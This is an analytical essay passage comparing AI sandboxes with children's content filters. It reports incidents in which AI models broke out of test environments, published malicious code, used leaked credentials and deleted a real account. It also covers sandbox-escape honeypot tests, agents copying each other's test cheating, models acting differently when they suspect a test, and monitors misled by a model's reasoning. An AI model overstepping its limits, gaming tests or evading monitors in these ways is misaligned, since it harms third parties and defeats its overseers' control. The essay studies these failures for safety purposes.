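Mythos 5 put malicious code in a package on a public repository of Python software, expecting its simulated target to install it. Fifteen real machines installed it, all apparently belonging to security companies that scan new software. One machine leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting an account. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it recognised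 that they were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays.

The fourth incident, from January 2026, is the most relevant to the third premise. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it could not complete the exercise. It tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, and seven more attempts during the session also failed. Unable to stop, it looked for other ways to continue and eventually broke into a third party's machine.

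Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. The third premise therefore doesn't require an AI to want freedom or power, since a system can cross a boundary just by continuing to work on a task after the permitted methods have run out. Similarly, a school gives a student a reason to get past its own filter when it assigns homework that depends on a blocked page.

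Anthropic then replayed parts of the sessions with small changes to see what would have stopped the models. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site in about 69 percent of unmodified replays. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67 percent), since the model had already accepted that it was. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

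Reminders also worked on Mythos 5, but their effect weakened within a few steps. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of which systems it could target came last in its context, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

These notices changed the model's behavior without blocking anything, much as a clear house rule might change a child's behavior. The effect on Mythos 5 wore off quickly once it was working on the task.

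How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the model and the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, or 21 percent. In its own first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 runs in which a model could have got online and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Most of the 141,000 presumably gave the model little reason to go online.

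### What a weakened sandbox measures

Real sandboxes sometimes have unintended gaps. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when they find one. The test, Siren, gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful, such as a file or credentials, outside it.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's honeypot system, Siren, has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a sound outer sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the flawed sandbox or permit it to use what is outside.

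The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. But they used what they found without reasonable justification in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the release of Mythos 5.2 gives higher figures for tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. These figures may be higher because they count any use, including use a model could justify. In both sets of figures, the rate fell by more than 90 percent from Mythos 5.

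Anthropic had weakened the barriers on purpose, so this fall reflects a change in how the newer models behaved when they had an opening, rather than stronger barriers. Greater skill also does not seem to make conduct worse. In a separate simulation, Anthropic set tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried to get out in 70 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable of the models it compared, never tried.

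However, Mythos 5.1 also misused outside resources in 12.7 percent of Siren's scenarios, so a perfect score on one test of conduct is evidently a poor predictor of results on another.

Conduct and barriers together determine how often something goes wrong. If *N* is the number of tasks, *g* the share in which the sandbox has a gap that the system can find, and *m* the share of those in which the system misuses it, the expected number of incidents is

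*N* × *g* × *m*.

Suppose a developer's systems carry out a million tasks, and one in 10,000 has such a gap. If the systems misuse 39 percent of the gaps, there will be 39 incidents. At 3.1 percent there will be about three, and if the developer also closes nine-tenths of the gaps, the expected number falls to 0.3. Real rates of misuse should be lower, because the scenarios are designed to elicit misuse.

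Siren measures a system's conduct, *m*, but provides no evidence about *g*, the gaps the system can find. A more capable system will probably find gaps that an earlier one missed, so *g* can rise while the sandbox stays the same. Conduct would then have to keep improving to hold the number of incidents steady.

### Suspicion of being tested

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

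*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives figures from Anthropic's general audits of Mythos 5.2. Investigators using tools that read the model's internal states judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32 percent.

For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose Mythos 5.2 would misuse outside resources as often as Mythos 5 when it did not suspect a test, and never when it did. If it suspected a test 43 percent of the time, its misuse rate would be 0.57 × 39 percent, or about 22 percent. For the rate to fall to 3.1 percent, it would have to suspect a test in about 92 percent of scenarios.

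If suspicion were as common as in the audits, it would therefore explain slightly less than half of the improvement. But the audits were different tests, and scenarios as contrived as Siren's might arouse much more suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. In simulations based on the four incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Whenever a model did so, it correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. Some of these models might have behaved better if they had thought the victims were real. As cheema points out, Anthropic has published little about whether such awareness improves or worsens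 Mythos 5.2's conduct, or by how much.

Surveys of children have a milder version of this problem, because a child may answer differently with a parent in the room. Researchers can record whether the parent was there, but they have a much harder time establishing whether a model suspects it is being tested.

### Learning from other agents

British children who had got past an age check had mostly learned how from friends. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, pick up cheating from one another. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one test of the finished code was faulty, so no correct answer could pass it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

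Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Only 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

A friend can teach a child both how to get past a check and that nobody minds. Vaid's experiments partly separate these two effects. When agents working alone saw a working cheat from an unnamed source, the number cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Among other agents working alone, who saw no cheat, 30 in 68 cheated after reading that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 in 68 who did not read this. For this model, apparent permission seems to have mattered more than knowing a method.

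Publicly rejecting a cheat did not undo its influence on other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A school that publicly punishes a pupil for using a proxy may have the same problem, because the punishment shows other pupils that the proxy works.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. After three rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating, compared with 12 percent when honest agents had posted warnings. In smaller teams where the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. A school likewise benefits from blocking a new way around its filter early.

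The spread also had limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents running the OpenAI model were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation if they had seen an accepted cheat (70 percent compared with 32 percent), but the effect nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Because nothing enforced the rule against cheating, the study is evidence about how conduct spreads, but not about whether agents would help one another defeat a sandbox.

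In one incident, some OpenAI agents used exploits that others had suggested. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the message board where these ideas spread unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How AI systems differ from children

A developer has several advantages over a parent. The most obvious is that an AI system runs on computers that the developer or a customer controls, whereas a child can borrow a friend's phone. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model for anyone to run.

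Developers can also repeat a test as often as they like. Anthropic could return Opus 4.7 to the moment when it found the real company, change one line and see what happened, whereas no researcher can put a teenager back in front of the same search results with a different warning on the screen. The evidence about what influences an AI model's conduct is therefore better, in some respects, than anything in the literature on children.

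Above all, a developer can train a model's motives directly, whereas parents influence what their children want slowly and with much less control. Anthropic scored how far its models twisted evidence to justify what they were doing, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in one stage of its training to 1.7 at the end. Still, Anthropic could not find a single cause of the problem in Mythos 5, and its pre-release tests had not shown how serious it was.

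Persistence is another difference that favours the AI system. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at about the 67th action of its session and published the malicious package at about the 1,400th. In between, it tried many email providers and used hundreds of actions to look for a phone number it could register with. By contrast, most of the children's visits to pornography services in Ofcom's tracking study were very short. A restriction that relies on tedium may stop most children but hardly slow down a system that doesn't get bored.

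If each attempt to get past a barrier had a 0.1 percent chance of success, a child who tried ten times would have about a 1 percent chance of getting through. An AI system that tried 1,300 times would have about a 73 percent chance. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. It overstates the system's advantage if the system repeats the same mistake, and understates it if the system learns from each failure.

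Another difference is that a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and they tend to share the same weaknesses. For example, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 all mistook the same real company for the target. Pupils at a school differ more from one another, so a filter that fails against one may still stop many of the rest. But better training reaches every new copy of a model at once, which no school can achieve with its pupils.

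The biggest difference between family filters and restrictions on AI systems may be how much harm a single failure can do. Researchers judge a family filter by averages, such as the number needed to filter, because one more exposure is rarely a disaster. An average is a poor guide if one failure could cause serious and irreversible harm. The four incidents did not come close to that; the repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, for example. But the harm a model can do after a failure is likely to grow with its abilities.

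Short sessions can work in the developer's favour. Those in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a sandbox that has to hold for one of them is more like a school's phone pouch than a filter that has to last for most of a childhood. But developers run enormous numbers of sessions, and a deployed system may have no end date.

### Restrictions as one layer

Imperfect restrictions can still be useful. If a sandbox stops nine in ten harmful actions and a monitor catches nine in ten of the rest, one in 100 gets past both. A restriction also stops accidents and half-hearted attempts, just as a filter blocks a bad site that a child reaches by mistyping an address.

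The evidence from 2026 supports both restricting models and improving their conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In Siren, Anthropic combined a clear statement of the sandbox's rules, a tool for reporting gaps and an automatic check on the model's actions. According to 杨, this reduced unjustified use of outside resources to zero in five models and 0.1 percent in Mythos 5. The report adds that such measures cannot replace a properly configured sandbox.

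But the one-in-100 calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, which misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. If the same mistake can mislead both the model and its monitor, a second layer adds much less protection than the calculation suggests.

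Restrictions can also make overseers careless. The icon for Wood's filter stayed on the screen after he disabled it, and Australian parents became less aware of their children's social media use once the age limit began. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where the January incident wasn't discovered until August. The models in its exercises ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released versions have. This is standard in such tests, but much safer when the isolation works. Anthropic's checks suggest that those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

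The supposed barrier also misled at least one model. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's site from the exercise's network. A child might similarly assume that any site the school's filter hasn't blocked is allowed. This mistake becomes more reasonable the more complete the restriction is said to be.

Much of this false confidence is avoidable. A developer can check a sandbox much as a parent can check a filter, by trying to reach an outside address from inside it before each test. That would reveal a connection left open by mistake, but it might well have missed the route Mythos 5 took, which depended on credentials the model had to find first.
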